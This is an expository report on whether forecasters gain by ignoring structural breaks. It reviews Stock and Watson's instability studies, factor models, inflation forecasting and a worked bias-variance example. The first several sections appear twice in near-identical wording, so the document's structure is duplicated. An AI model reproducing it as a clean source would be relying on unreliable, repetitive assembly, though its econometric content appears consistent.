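# Does Ignoring Structural Breaks Improve Time-Series Forecasts?

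## What is a structural break, and what choices does it leave a forecaster?

A structural break is a lasting change in one or more parameters of the process that generates a time series. A time series is a quantity recorded at regular intervals, such as monthly inflation or quarterly output. Its parameters are the fixed numbers in the equation that describes its behaviour, such as its average level or the strength of its response to interest rates. Clements and Hendry (2006), in *Forecasting with breaks*, define the term similarly, as a permanent change in a model's parameter vector.

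Breaks trouble forecasters because statistical forecasting usually means estimating a relationship from past data and projecting it forward. If the relationship changed five years ago, most of a thirty-year data set comes from a relationship that no longer holds. The forecaster can discard the data from before the break, but must then estimate when the break happened and estimate the new parameters from the observations since, which may be few. Errors in both estimates pass into the forecast, and they can do more harm than the break would have done. The forecaster therefore has to choose between modelling the break and ignoring it. This choice comes up often. In *Evidence on Structural Instability in Macroeconomic Time Series Relations*, Stock and Watson (1994) found widespread instability in a sample of 76 monthly US series.

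### The forecasting model and the break

The simplest forecasting regression predicts the next value of a series from something the forecaster can observe today:

yₜ₊₁ = α + βxₜ + uₜ₊₁

Here y is the series to forecast, x is the predictor, α is the intercept and β is the slope. The last term, u, is noise that cannot be predicted from x, with mean zero and variance σ². The forecaster has to estimate α and β, usually by ordinary least squares, which picks the values that minimise the sum of squared gaps between fitted and actual outcomes. The stretch of past observations used in this estimation is the estimation window.

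In a first-order autoregression, or AR(1), the predictor is the latest value of the series itself:

yₜ₊₁ = α + βyₜ + uₜ₊₁

If α = 1, β = 0.5 and the series is at 4 today, the forecast is 3 for the next period and 2.5 for the one after, and later forecasts approach the long-run mean, α/(1 − β) = 2. With a slope closer to 1, the forecasts return to the mean more slowly. These models are crude but hard to beat. Pesaran and Timmermann (2003), in *Small Sample Properties of Forecasts from Autoregressive Models under Structural Breaks*, note that forecast competitions frequently use them as the benchmark.

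A single break splits the series in two. The parameters are α₁, β₁ and σ₁² up to and including observation T₁, the break date, and α₂, β₂ and σ₂² from the next observation onwards. A break may change all the coefficients or only some of them. Casini and Perron (2018) point out in *Structural Breaks in Time Series* that when only some change, a forecaster can get more precise estimates by holding the others constant across the break.

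The effect on forecasts depends on which parameter changes. In the AR(1) above, raising the intercept from 1 to 2 doubles the long-run mean from 2 to 4. Econometricians call a change in the long-run mean a location shift. Raising the slope from 0.5 to 0.75, with the intercept still at 1, shifts the mean by the same amount and also makes the series more persistent. In a regression with an outside predictor, a slope break means that the predictor gains or loses predictive value. *Forecasting in the Presence of Instabilities* (Rossi, 2021) gives the example of the price of oil, which helped predict stock prices in the 1970s but later stopped doing so.

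A break in the noise variance need not affect the point forecast (the single number the forecaster announces), but it does affect the range of uncertainty around that number, as Hansen (2012) observes in *Structural Breaks*, a set of lectures on forecasting. In Hansen's forecasting equation for US GDP, the estimated error variance fell from 14.8 before a break in 1983 to 4.9 after it.

Even a large break in the coefficients may leave a particular forecast unchanged. Suppose the slope of an AR(1) rises from 0.5 to 0.75 while the intercept falls from 1 to 0.5, which keeps the long-run mean at 2. If the latest observation is 6, the old parameters give a forecast of 4 and the new ones a forecast of 5. If the latest observation is 2, both give a forecast of 2. Boot and Pick (2019), in *Does modeling a structural break improve forecast accuracy?*, point out that in regressions generally, the current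 values of the predictors can make a large parameter change irrelevant or magnify a small one. Rossi argues that parameter breaks are neither necessary nor sufficient for a change in forecasting performance, so forecasters should evaluate their forecasts directly instead of testing for parameter breaks.

Real series can break more than once. Much of the theory assumes a single break because that makes the arithmetic easy to follow, but some of the intuition fails when there are more. In *Selection of Estimation Window in the Presence of Breaks*, Pesaran and Timmermann (2006) give the example of parameters that shift and later return to their earlier values, which makes the oldest data more useful than the data in the middle.

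### How to score a forecast

The usual yardstick is the mean squared forecast error, or MSFE: the expected square of the gap between outcome and forecast. To see what goes into it, let m be the forecast that someone who knew the true post-break parameters would make, and let f be the forecast actually made. The outcome is m plus noise, so the forecast error is

y − f = u + (m − f)

The future noise u is independent of the past data that went into f, so when one squares this expression and takes the average, the product of the two parts drops out. What remains has three terms:

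MSFE = σ² + (E[f] − m)² + Var(f)

No choice of estimation window can reduce the expected squared error below σ², the variance of the noise. The squared bias is the next component of that error. Bias is the amount by which the forecast would miss m on average if history were rerun many times with fresh noise. *Adaptive Window Selection for Financial Risk Forecasting* gives a simple illustration of bias.

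## What is a structural break, and what choices does it leave a forecaster?

A structural break is a lasting change in one or more parameters of the process that generates a time series. A time series is a quantity recorded at regular intervals, such as monthly inflation or quarterly output. Its parameters are the fixed numbers in the equation that describes its behaviour, such as its average level or the strength of its response to interest rates. Clements and Hendry (2006), in *Forecasting with breaks*, similarly define a structural break as a permanent change in a model's parameter vector.

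Forecasters usually estimate a relationship on past data and project it forward. If a structural break changed that relationship five years ago, most of a thirty-year data set reflects a relationship that no longer holds. The forecaster can discard the data from before the break, but must then estimate when the break happened and what the new parameters are, possibly from few observations. Errors in both estimates carry into the forecast and can make it less accurate than if the forecaster had ignored the break. The forecaster therefore has to choose between modelling a break and ignoring it. This choice comes up often. In *Evidence on Structural Instability in Macroeconomic Time Series Relations*, Stock and Watson (1994) found widespread instability in a sample of 76 monthly US series.

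### The forecasting model and the break

The simplest forecasting regression predicts the next value of a series from something the forecaster can observe today:

yₜ₊₁ = α + βxₜ + uₜ₊₁

Here y is the series to forecast, x is the predictor, α is the intercept and β is the slope. The last term, u, is noise, the part of y that can't be predicted from x. It has mean zero and variance σ². The forecaster has to estimate α and β, usually by ordinary least squares, which picks the values that minimise the sum of squared differences between fitted and actual outcomes. The stretch of past observations used to estimate them is the estimation window.

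In a first-order autoregression, or AR(1), the predictor is the latest value of the series itself:

yₜ₊₁ = α + βyₜ + uₜ₊₁

If α = 1, β = 0.5 and the series is at 4 today, the forecasts for the next two periods are 3 and 2.5, and later forecasts approach the long-run mean, α/(1 − β) = 2. The return to the mean is slower when β is closer to 1. These models are crude but hard to beat. Pesaran and Timmermann (2003), in *Small Sample Properties of Forecasts from Autoregressive Models under Structural Breaks*, note that forecast competitions frequently use them as the benchmark.

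A single break splits the history of the series in two at the break date, T₁, the last observation before the change. The parameters are α₁, β₁ and σ₁² up to and including T₁, and α₂, β₂ and σ₂² afterwards. A break may change all the coefficients or only some of them. Casini and Perron (2018) point out in *Structural Breaks in Time Series* that when some coefficients do not change, a forecaster can get more precise estimates by holding them constant across the break.

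The effect on forecasts depends on which parameter changes. In the AR(1) above, a rise in the intercept from 1 to 2 doubles the long-run mean from 2 to 4. Econometricians call a change in the long-run mean a location shift. A rise in the slope from 0.5 to 0.75, with the intercept still at 1, also raises the mean from 2 to 4, and it makes the series more persistent. In a regression with an outside predictor, a slope break makes the predictor more or less useful. Rossi (2021), in *Forecasting in the Presence of Instabilities*, gives the example of oil prices, which helped predict stock prices in the 1970s but later stopped doing so.

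Hansen (2012), in the lecture *Structural Breaks*, observes that breaks in the noise variance need not affect the point forecast (the single number the forecaster announces), though they do affect the range of uncertainty around it. In Hansen's forecasting equation for US GDP, the estimated error variance fell from 14.8 to 4.9 after a break in 1983.

Even a large break in the coefficients may leave a particular forecast unchanged. Suppose the slope of the AR(1) rises from 0.5 to 0.75 while the intercept falls from 1 to 0.5, so the long-run mean stays at 2. If the latest observation is 6, the old parameters give a forecast of 4 and the new ones a forecast of 5. If the latest observation is 2, both give 2. Boot and Pick (2019), in *Does modeling a structural break improve forecast accuracy?*, make this point for regressions in general: the current values of the predictors can make a large parameter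 change irrelevant or magnify a small one. Rossi argues that parameter breaks are neither necessary nor sufficient for a change in forecasting performance, and that researchers should evaluate the forecasts themselves instead of testing for such breaks.

Real series can break more than once. Much of the theory assumes a single break because this keeps the arithmetic simple, but some of the resulting intuition is wrong when there is a second. Pesaran and Timmermann (2006), in *Selection of Estimation Window in the Presence of Breaks*, mention parameters that shift and later shift back, in which case the oldest data may be more useful than data from between the breaks.

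### How to score a forecast

The usual yardstick is the mean squared forecast error, or MSFE: the expected square of the gap between outcome and forecast. To see what goes into it, let m be the forecast that someone who knew the true post-break parameters would make, and let f be the forecast actually made. The outcome y is m plus noise, so the forecast error is

y − f = u + (m − f)

The future noise u is independent of the past data that went into f. When one squares the error and takes the average, the product of the two parts therefore drops out, which leaves

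MSFE = σ² + (E[f] − m)² + Var(f)

The first term is the variance of the noise. It sets a floor that no choice of estimation window can lower.

The middle term is the squared bias. Bias is the amount by which the forecast would miss m on average if one could rerun history many times with fresh noise. *Adaptive Window Selection for Financial Risk Forecasting* (2026) illustrates this with 250 observations around one mean followed by 250 around another. Ignoring noise, the average of all 500 is halfway between the two means, so as a forecast of the next observation it is off by half the shift.

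Var(f) is the estimation variance, the part of the MSFE that comes from estimating the parameters on a limited sample. It would exist even if the series had never broken. For an AR(1) with constant parameters and a window of T observations, Pesaran and Timmermann's 2003 paper gives the MSFE as approximately σ²(1 + 2/T), so estimation adds about 1% to the noise variance with 200 observations and about 8% with 25.

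Boot and Pick write both main strategies in this form for a regression whose break date the forecaster knows. Estimating the model only on data from after the break gives an unbiased forecast, but with the estimation variance of a short sample. Using all the data reduces that variance, at least when the noise has not changed, but adds a bias that grows with the size of the break and the share of pre-break observations in the window. Using all the data forecasts better when the squared bias is smaller than the reduction in variance, as it is for small enough breaks.

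All of this assumes that squared error is the right measure of loss. The balance could be different for a forecaster who cares about the average absolute error, or who minds errors in one direction more than in the other. The research on ignoring breaks mostly uses the MSFE.

### The forecaster's options

A forecaster who knows of a break, or suspects one, has several possible responses.

- Keep all the data. The forecaster estimates the model on every observation with equal weight, as if no break had occurred. The result is the full-sample forecast.
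- Keep only the data from after the break. This gives the post-break forecast. Pesaran and Timmermann's 2006 paper calls it the standard solution, and Hansen recommends it as a simple rule that seems to work as well as anything else. It requires a break date, which the forecaster usually has to estimate.
- Keep some of the older data. The estimation window then starts before the break but later than the beginning of the series. One can pick the starting point with a formula that balances bias against estimation variance, or try many starting points and see which would have forecast the most recent observations best. A rolling window is a blunter tool. It has a fixed length and drops the oldest observation as each new one arrives, so the pre-break data eventually leave it without anyone having to date the break.
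- Give old data less weight. The forecaster can do this directly, or by averaging forecasts from windows of different lengths. The newest observations enter every window in such an average and the oldest enter only the longest, so averaging also down-weights the past. A simple blend of the full-sample and post-break forecasts has the same effect.
- Let the parameters drift. In a time-varying-parameter model the coefficients may change a little every period. In the version that Stock and Watson used, each coefficient equals its previous value plus a small random step, and an updating rule called the Kalman filter revises the estimates as each observation comes in.

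These options differ a good deal in what the forecaster has to know. The balancing formula requires the break date, the size of the break and the noise variance on either side of it. Averaging across windows can work without any of these. Pesaran and Timmermann proposed it for that reason, arguing that in practice forecasters estimate both the timing and the size of breaks poorly. A rolling window requires only a length, but the method doesn't specify what length to use. Stock and Watson tried ten and twenty years of monthly data. Researchers are still studying how to choose the length, and *Rolling Window Selection in FAR Models with Structural Instabilities* (2026) proposes a procedure for regressions whose predictors are common factors estimated from the data.

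### What "ignoring a break" means

The phrase has two meanings, and the difference matters for reading the evidence.

A forecaster can estimate the model once, on the data available when the first forecast is due, and reuse those parameters for every later forecast. Clark and McCracken (2011), in *Advances in Forecast Evaluation*, call this the fixed scheme. Stock and Watson included models of this sort, with parameters estimated on data up to December 1978 and then used unchanged for fifteen years of monthly forecasts. Such a model never adjusts to a break that occurs after the estimation date.

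Alternatively, the forecaster can re-estimate the model each period on all the data so far, weighted equally. This is called recursive estimation, or an expanding window. It makes no allowance for breaks either, but after a break, the share of pre-break data falls as new observations arrive, so the bias shrinks too, though slowly if the series was already long.

Authors classify recursive estimation differently. Stock and Watson call it moderately adaptive and group it with rolling windows. Pesaran and Timmermann use the same equal-weighted estimate on all observations as their benchmark for a forecast that ignores breaks, and Boot and Pick also take ignoring a break to mean fitting one set of parameters to the full sample. In this report, as is usual in this literature, ignoring a break means forecasting from the full sample and re-estimating the parameters as new data arrive, unless the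 text specifies a fixed model. Evidence that this does little harm does not justify using a model that has not been re-estimated for years.

### Breaks before and after the forecast

The discussion so far assumes that the break has already happened and that at least a few observations from the new regime are available. A break can also occur after the forecaster issues the forecast but before the outcome. No choice of window helps in that case, because every past observation predates the new parameters. Pesaran and Timmermann rule this case out by assuming that no new break occurs in the forecast period.

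Some methods try to forecast future breaks. *Forecasting Time Series Subject to Multiple Structural Breaks* (Pesaran, Pettenuzzo and Timmermann) uses the size and duration of past breaks to allow for new ones over the forecast horizon. *Forecasting in the presence of in-sample and out-of-sample breaks* (Xu and Perron, 2024) treats the parameters as subject to random shifts and models the probability that one occurs. Forecasting a break is harder than deciding what to do about one that has already happened, and the choice between full-sample and post-break forecasts concerns only past breaks.

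### A running example

One small case will serve for most of the calculations that follow. A series consists of a mean plus noise, and the mean shifts once:

yₜ = μ₁ + eₜ for observations 1 to 80

yₜ = μ₂ + eₜ for observations 81 to 100

The noise e is independent across periods and has constant variance σ². The break date is 80, so quarterly data would cover twenty years under the old mean and five under the new one. The task is to forecast observation 101, which also has mean μ₂.

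The full-sample forecast is the average of all 100 observations, and the post-break forecast is the average of the last 20. A forecaster who wants to keep some older data might average the last 30 or 50. At first, the forecaster knows the date of the shift but neither mean; later in the report, the date is unknown too. The size of the shift, μ₂ − μ₁, is not fixed, because whether ignoring the break improves the forecast depends on how large the shift is relative to the noise.

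The example is deliberately simple. The model has no predictor, so a change in the mean changes the ideal forecast by the same amount, and a large break in the parameters always matters for the forecast. The noise variance is also constant, so observations from before the break are as precise as those from after it, and the only problem with using them is that they come from a distribution with the wrong mean.

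## What did Stock and Watson find when they forecast with unstable relationships?

The mean in the running example shifts once, on a definite date. Forecasters who work with real data seldom know whether a relationship has broken, let alone when. To see how much this matters in practice, Stock and Watson measured how common instability was in a large collection of US series, then compared forecasting methods that adapt quickly to changing parameters with methods that adapt slowly or never. The study circulated as a working paper in 1994 and appeared in a journal in 1996. Its results support a narrower conclusion than the common summary that ignoring breaks gave the best forecasts.

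### How common was instability?

The 76 monthly series run from January 1959 to December 1993 and cover output, employment, orders, inventories, prices, interest rates, money and credit, and a few other areas. Stock and Watson chose them by judgement, because a random draw from a large database would have included too many near-duplicates, such as price indices for individual industries. They converted most of the series to monthly changes or growth rates.

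For each of the 76 series, they fitted an autoregression that predicts this month's value from the previous six. They then added six past values of a second series, trying each of the other 75 in turn, which gave 5,700 pairs. Using past interest rates to help predict inflation counts as a separate pair from using past inflation to help predict interest rates. The pairs overlap heavily, so they provide far fewer than 5,700 independent pieces of evidence.

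The study applied several tests for different kinds of instability to these equations. The sup-Wald test is designed to detect a single abrupt break at an unknown date. Stock (2004), in *Structural Stability and Models of the Business Cycle*, explains how it works in an equation with one slope. If the date of a possible break is known, a researcher can add a term that lets the slope change on that date and check whether the term's t-statistic exceeds 1.96 in absolute value, the usual 5% threshold. If the date is unknown, the researcher repeats the calculation at every candidate date and keeps the largest absolute value. Testing many dates makes a large value more likely to occur by chance, so the threshold rises to 2.95 when the search covers the middle 70% of the sample.

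The Nyblom test checks for coefficients that change a little every period. CUSUM tests add up a model's errors over time, and a long run of errors in the same direction suggests that the intercept has shifted.

In the single-series equations, the sup-Wald test rejected stability at the 5% level for half of the 76 series, including all the interest-rate and inflation series. The Nyblom test rejected it for 19.7%, but only 5.3% when Stock and Watson used a version that allows the error variance to change over time. A 5% test rejects about 5% of the time even when the relationship is stable, so 5.3% is roughly what chance would produce.

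This drop may mean that the original test had mostly detected changes in the size of the noise, which need not affect a point forecast. Stock and Watson were reluctant to accept that explanation. They argued that drifting coefficients themselves make the error variance change, so a test that corrects for changing variance is likely to miss some real instability. The numbers fit either explanation. They report no similar before-and-after comparison for the sup-Wald test, so it is hard to tell how many of its rejections reflect changes in the coefficients.

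The evidence from the pairs is stronger, but it also depends on the test. At the 10% level used for all these tests, a Nyblom test of the intercept and the coefficients on the added predictor rejected stability in 70% of pairs, and in almost 60% after allowing for changing variance. The sup-Wald test rejected it in about 60%. A Nyblom test of all the coefficients together rejected it in only 23%, or 11% after allowing for changing variance.

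The CUSUM test rejected stability much less often than the sup-Wald test, and Stock and Watson concluded that intercept shifts were not a major feature of these data. This makes the sample a fairly easy test for methods that ignore breaks, because a slope change, unlike a shift in the mean, may not affect every forecast.

The tests also suggested that a forecaster who adapted fast enough might have exploited temporary relationships. Over the whole period, the price of crude oil helped to predict only 23% of the other series, yet the sup-Wald test rejected stability in 61% of the equations that used it. A predictor that helped for only part of the period can look useless on average.

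### Sixteen forecasting models

Stock and Watson tested eight methods, each in a single-series and a two-series version: a model never updated after December 1978, recursive estimation, rolling windows of ten and twenty years, and four time-varying-parameter models. They used each model to forecast one month ahead, for up to 180 months from January 1979. They chose that starting date so that the forecasts would cover the turbulence of the late 1970s and early 1980s. The break dates they estimated for the pairs of series cluster around 1974–75 and 1980–81, so many of the apparent breaks came shortly before or after forecasting began.

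In a time-varying-parameter model, the forecaster must choose how far the coefficients may move each month. Stock and Watson measured this drift rate as the variance of a coefficient's monthly step relative to the variance of the noise, and preset it at four values between 0.005 and 0.03. They rescaled the series so that they could use the same four rates throughout. They would have liked to try estimating the rate from the data for each equation, but with tens of thousands of equations the computation was impractical at the time. A drift rate of zero would in effect give recursive estimation, which weights all past observations equally, so the four rates show what happens as a forecaster moves further from equal weights.

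The table compares the other single-series methods with the recursive autoregression. Ratios above 1 mean that the recursive forecast had the lower MSFE.

| Single-series method | Share of series in which recursive estimation had the lower MSFE | Median MSFE ratio | Lowest ratio | Highest ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never updated | 64% | 1.003 | 0.959 | 1.158 |
| Rolling window, 20 years | 80% | 1.004 | 0.977 | 1.076 |
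| Rolling window, 10 years | 88% | 1.017 | 0.967 | 1.076 |
| Drift rate 0.005 | 63% | 1.002 | 0.988 | 1.035 |
| Drift rate 0.010 | 82% | 1.007 | 0.976 | 1.107 |
| Drift rate 0.020 | 89% | 1.024 | 0.969 | 1.269 |
| Drift rate 0.030 | 93% | 1.040 | 0.973 | 1.413 |

Recursive estimation had the lower MSFE more often than any alternative, but for a typical series the choice of method hardly mattered. The median gap between the recursive model and the model that was never updated was 0.3%. Stock and Watson give no standard errors for the MSFE ratios, so a gap that small is weak evidence that one method is better. It is clearer that accuracy fell steadily as the drift rate rose, and that the methods differed far more in their worst results than in their typical ones.

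The worst results were more extreme in the two-series models. In the worst 1% of pairs, the never-updated model's MSFE was at least 28% higher than the recursive single-series benchmark's, and in one pair it was more than twice as high. With recursive estimation, the two-series model's MSFE was at least 8% above the benchmark in the worst 1% of pairs and 26% above it in one pair. Very fast adaptation was also risky. With the highest drift rate, the MSFE was at least 43% above the benchmark in the worst 1% of pairs.

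Stock and Watson concluded that recursive estimation was usually best or nearly best. Their main evidence is that the recursive two-series model had a mean squared forecast error within 1.4% of the best of all sixteen models in half of the pairs, and within 8.7% in 99% of pairs.

Results for individual series varied widely around the averages. For consumer price inflation, the single-series model with a drift rate of 0.02 had the lowest MSFE of all sixteen models in 85% of pairs, though that drift rate did badly on average across all series. Interest rates showed the opposite pattern. The sup-Wald test had rejected stability for all of them, but a model that was never updated had the lowest MSFE in 97% of pairs for the three-month Treasury bill rate. This may be because the re-estimated models were fitted to the unusual months at the start of the 1980s and the never-updated models were not,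 but the study does not test this explanation. A rejection of stability was a poor guide to whether a series needed an adaptive model.

Stock and Watson checked this more directly by looking only at pairs where a Nyblom test had rejected stability on data up to 1978. Time-varying-parameter models came first in about 32% of these pairs, compared with 27% of all pairs. Never-updated models came first in 23%, compared with 30% of all pairs. These differences are in the expected direction, but Stock and Watson considered them small enough to say that the adaptive models performed similarly whether or not the test had found instability.

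### Did ignoring breaks do best?

Never-updated or recursive models had the lowest MSFE in 57% of the 5,700 pairs, while two-series time-varying-parameter models had it in only 10%. The 57% combines two quite different policies, never updating (30%) and recursive estimation (27%). Elsewhere in the paper, Stock and Watson group recursive estimation with the adaptive methods. Under that grouping, adaptive models came first in about 70% of pairs, and Stock and Watson describe the evidence that they outperform fixed models as strong.

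The 10% figure leaves out the single-series time-varying-parameter models. Including them raises the share to 27%, but that total comes from eight of the sixteen models, while the 57% comes from only four.

Another weakness of counting winners is that it ignores close second places and disastrous forecasts. Never-updated models came first slightly more often than recursive ones, but recursive estimation had the lower MSFE in most head-to-head comparisons, and its failures were much milder. Those two results are stronger evidence for recursive estimation than the 57%.

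So if ignoring breaks means recursive estimation, Stock and Watson's results favour it over the alternatives they tried. But none of their sixteen models used the most obvious alternative, which is to discard the data from before an estimated break. They estimated break dates only as part of their testing, and their rolling windows dropped old data without regard to any break. The study therefore provides no direct evidence on whether to forecast from the full sample or only from post-break data.

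The result is stronger evidence against the four drift rates tested than against time-varying parameters in general. The slowest rate performed almost as well as recursive estimation, and the best rate for inflation was far too fast for most other series. Choosing a suitable rate for each series might have improved the forecasts, but estimating those rates would have introduced errors too.

In the study, equal-weight updating generally forecast better than these standard methods of faster adaptation, probably because the faster methods increased estimation variance by more than they reduced bias. Stock and Watson caution that the numbers depend on the forecast period, and they forecast only one month ahead. Other researchers have since made similar comparisons with larger data sets and longer horizons.

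### The published article and Stock's later essays

The figures above are from the 1994 working paper. The abstract of the 1996 article describes the same experiment, with 76 series, 5,700 pairs and sixteen models, but Stock and Watson draw a different conclusion from the forecasts. They ended the working paper's abstract by reporting that adaptive models, particularly time-varying-parameter models, had "limited success" in improving on fixed or recursive forecasts. In the published abstract, they replaced that sentence with one saying that the stability tests and the forecast comparisons both point to substantial instability in a significant fraction of the models.

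The two statements are compatible, and the working paper already contains the reasoning behind the second. Over the full sample, the added predictor was statistically significant at the 10% level in 58% of pairs. But when both models used recursive estimation, adding the predictor lowered the MSFE in only 38% of pairs. Stock and Watson calculate that this gap is too wide for stable relationships, even after allowing for false positives. Poor forecasts can therefore be evidence that a relationship is unstable, even if no available method can use that instability to improve forecasts. The published abstract does not mention ignoring breaks.

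In a later essay, *The Econometric Analysis of Business Cycles* (2004), Stock cites the article as evidence of instability, which he calls a substantial practical problem for real-time forecasters. He illustrates the problem with forecasts of US output growth a year ahead. From 1971 to 1984, adding the term spread (the gap between long-term and overnight interest rates) to an autoregression cut the MSFE by about half. From 1985 to 1999, the model with the term spread had an MSFE two and a half times that of the autoregression.

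Stock thinks reliable forecasts may still be possible with relationships this unstable. Forecasters can model the drift in the parameters or switch between models as their performance changes. Simple switching rules, such as using whichever model had worked best over the previous two years, did badly because they tend to select models that were merely lucky. Stock found it more promising to keep the parameters constant but use many predictors. If each predictor's relationship with the target changes at a different time and in a different way, the changes partly cancel out in the combined forecast.

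### Factor models: splitting one part of the model

A dynamic factor model is one way to draw on many predictors. It assumes that a handful of unobserved common factors account for most of the movement that economic series share:

Xᵢₜ = λᵢFₜ + eᵢₜ

Here Xᵢₜ is the value of series i at time t, Fₜ contains the common factors, and eᵢₜ is the component specific to that series. The loadings, λᵢ, measure how strongly the series responds to each factor. The forecaster estimates the factors from all the series together, then uses a separate regression to predict each series from the factors and recent values of its specific component.

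This two-step structure lets a forecaster allow for a break in one part of the model and ignore it in another. In *Forecasting in Dynamic Factor Models Subject to Structural Instability*, Stock and Watson (2009) examined which combination worked best for forecasting 144 quarterly US series four quarters ahead, using data from 1959 to 2006. They assumed a single break at the start of 1984, around when US output became much less volatile.

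Stock and Watson found more instability in the forecasting regressions than in the loadings. At the 5% level, they rejected stable forecasting coefficients for 84% of the series and stable loadings for 41%. The estimated factors changed little. Stock and Watson estimated four factors on the full sample and three on each side of 1984, and the full-sample factors captured nearly all of the variation in the factors from the two subsamples. This is probably because loading shifts in different directions largely average out when the factors are estimated from about a hundred series.

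They then compared three versions of the model:

| What the forecaster estimates separately before and after 1984 | Average MSE before 1984 | Average MSE from 1984 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | baseline | baseline |
| The forecasting coefficients only | 9% lower than baseline | 25% lower than baseline |
| The factors and the forecasting coefficients | 1% higher than with split coefficients only | 7% higher than with split coefficients only |

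Stock and Watson's forecasts were most accurate when they ignored the break in estimating the factors but allowed for it in estimating the forecasting coefficients. For GDP growth after 1984, estimating the coefficients separately on each side of the break reduced the mean squared error by 31%, but estimating the factors separately as well raised it by 17%. The general pattern held when they changed the number of factors.

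The 25% improvement overstates what a forecaster could have gained by allowing for the break, because the errors are in-sample, meaning the regressions were judged on the same data used to estimate their coefficients. Coefficients fitted only to the period after 1984 will tend to fit that period better even if nothing changed. With nine coefficients and 92 quarters, this artificial gain would be roughly 5% if the errors were independent. But errors in four-quarter forecasts overlap and so are not independent, which could make the artificial gain several times larger. Stock and Watson acknowledge that the results might not carry over to genuine forecasts.

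Stock and Watson also took the break date, 1984, from earlier research on the US economy and treated it as known, although they note that it is really an estimate. A forecaster in 1986 would not have known the date or had 23 years of post-break data. The finding about the factors is less vulnerable to these objections, since splitting them made the fit worse even in-sample.

### Inflation: when a change in variance matters

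Inflation was already an exception in the 1994 results, where it favoured models with fairly fast drift. Stock and Watson (2007), in *Why Has U.S. Inflation Become Harder to Forecast?*, offer an explanation. They treat quarterly inflation as the sum of a trend and temporary noise:

πₜ = τₜ + ηₜ

τₜ = τₜ₋₁ + εₜ

Inflation is π and its trend is τ. A temporary shock η affects inflation for only one quarter, while a permanent shock ε moves the trend and so affects all later quarters. The best forecast is the current estimate of the trend.

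The forecaster has to judge how much of the latest change in inflation is permanent, and the answer depends on the relative variances of the permanent and temporary shocks. Stock and Watson found that the variance of the temporary shocks stayed roughly constant from the 1950s onwards, while the variance of the permanent shocks changed a great deal. The standard deviation of the permanent shocks was about 0.5 percentage points until 1970, nearly 1.5 points from 1970 to 1983, and less than 0.2 points after 1990.

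These changes in variance alter the model's ideal point forecast. That forecast is a weighted average of past inflation in which each quarter has θ times the weight of the quarter after it. Stock and Watson estimate θ at about 0.25 for the 1970s, which puts 75% of the weight on the latest quarter and 19% on the one before. For 1984–2004 they estimate it at about 0.65, which changes those weights to 35% and 23%. When most shocks are temporary, a forecaster should average over a longer stretch of the past.

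Recursive autoregressions handled this poorly. Their coefficients had to change in the mid-1980s, and even with the right coefficients, an autoregression with few lags had become a worse approximation to the behaviour of inflation. Atkeson and Ohanian had proposed a much cruder rule in 2001, which predicts that inflation over the next year will equal its average over the past year. The rule's MSFE was 6% higher than the recursive autoregression's from 1970 to 1983, but 11% lower from 1984 to 2004. According to Stock and Watson, the rule did well in the later period because its equal weights on four quarters happened to be close to ideal for year-ahead forecasts.

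A model that Nelson and Schwert estimated on data from 1953 to 1971 had a similar history. It forecast badly in the late 1970s and early 1980s, then very well once the permanent shocks shrank back to their earlier size. Someone judging it in 2004 could have concluded that its parameters didn't need updating. Stock and Watson thought it unwise to rely on any fixed-parameter model of inflation, because the variances could change again.

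Based on their out-of-sample comparisons, Stock and Watson suggested two alternatives. One is the trend model above with variances that change over time. The other keeps the same form but re-estimates θ on a ten-year rolling window, which is simpler but adapts more slowly. Rolling windows had done poorly in the 1994 study, where single-series models had seven coefficients to estimate and two-series models had thirteen. The inflation model's weights depend only on θ, so a short window probably adds much less estimation variance.

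## Why can data from before a break improve a forecast?

Stock and Watson could not measure bias and estimation variance separately, because nobody knows the true parameters of a real series. In the running example we choose the parameters, so we can calculate both exactly. For now, we assume the forecaster knows the break date, which is the most favourable case for modelling the break.

### The trade-off in the running example

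The mean shifts from μ₁ to μ₂ after the 80th of the 100 observations. The noise has variance 1, so the shift d = μ₂ − μ₁ is in standard deviations of the noise.

The post-break forecast is unbiased, and the variance of an average of 20 independent observations is 1/20. The forecast's MSFE is therefore 1 + 0.05 = 1.05, whatever the size of the shift.

The full-sample forecast has an expected value of 0.8μ₁ + 0.2μ₂, which is 0.8d away from μ₂, and a variance of only 1/100. Adding the squared bias and the variance to the noise gives

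full-sample MSFE = 1.01 + 0.64d²

The two forecasts are equally accurate when 0.64d² = 0.04, or d = 0.25. If the series were quarterly growth with a noise standard deviation of two percentage points, this would be a shift of half a percentage point.

| Shift d | Post-break MSFE | Full-sample MSFE | Effect of ignoring the break |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.05 | 1.010 | −0.040 |
| 0.1 | 1.05 | 1.016 | −0.034 |
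| 0.25 | 1.05 | 1.050 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 1.05 | 1.170 | +0.120 |
| 1 | 1.05 | 1.650 | +0.600 |

Ignoring the break can lower the MSFE by at most 0.04, which is all the estimation variance that the older data can remove. The reduction is that large only if the mean did not shift. Ignoring the break can also raise the MSFE, and this increase has no upper limit because the squared bias grows with the size of the shift.

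A forecaster who is unsure about the size of the shift should therefore consider the average of d², not the most likely value of d. Suppose there is a 90% chance that the mean did not move and a 10% chance that it moved by one standard deviation. The full-sample forecast is better in the likely case, but its expected MSFE is 1.01 + 0.64 × 0.1 = 1.074, compared with 1.05 for the post-break forecast. The full-sample forecast has the lower expected MSFE of the two only if the chance of the large shift is below about 6%. Similarly, if ten of 100 series had shifted by one standard deviation and the rest not at all, ignoring breaks would give the better forecast for 90 series but a higher average MSFE across all 100.

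### The break-even point is one standard error

The same calculation works for any sample. Let T₁ be the number of observations before the break, n the number after it, T the total and σ² the noise variance. Using the full sample adds a squared bias of (T₁/T)²d² and reduces the estimation variance by σ²(1/n − 1/T). Setting the first below the second and simplifying gives the condition for the full sample to forecast better:

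d² < σ²(1/T₁ + 1/n)

The forecaster would estimate the shift as the difference between the two subsample averages. The right-hand side is the variance of that estimate, and its square root is the standard error. In the running example, the standard error is √(1/80 + 1/20) = 0.25, which equals the break-even shift.

The standardised break size is the change that the break makes to the forecast, divided by the standard error of estimating that change when the break date is known. The full sample gives the better forecast when this ratio is below 1. Breaks that small are hard to detect. Even at a ratio of 1, a 5% test at the correct date would detect the break in only about 17% of samples.

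The threshold also falls as post-break data accumulate, because the standard error shrinks. With 80 observations before the break, the break-even shift is 0.46 when there are five observations after it, 0.25 when there are 20 and 0.16 when there are 80. A shift of 0.3 is therefore worth ignoring after five quarters but not after 20. The largest possible gain from ignoring a break also shrinks, from 0.19 with five post-break observations to 0.006 with 80, so pre-break data help mainly when the break is recent.

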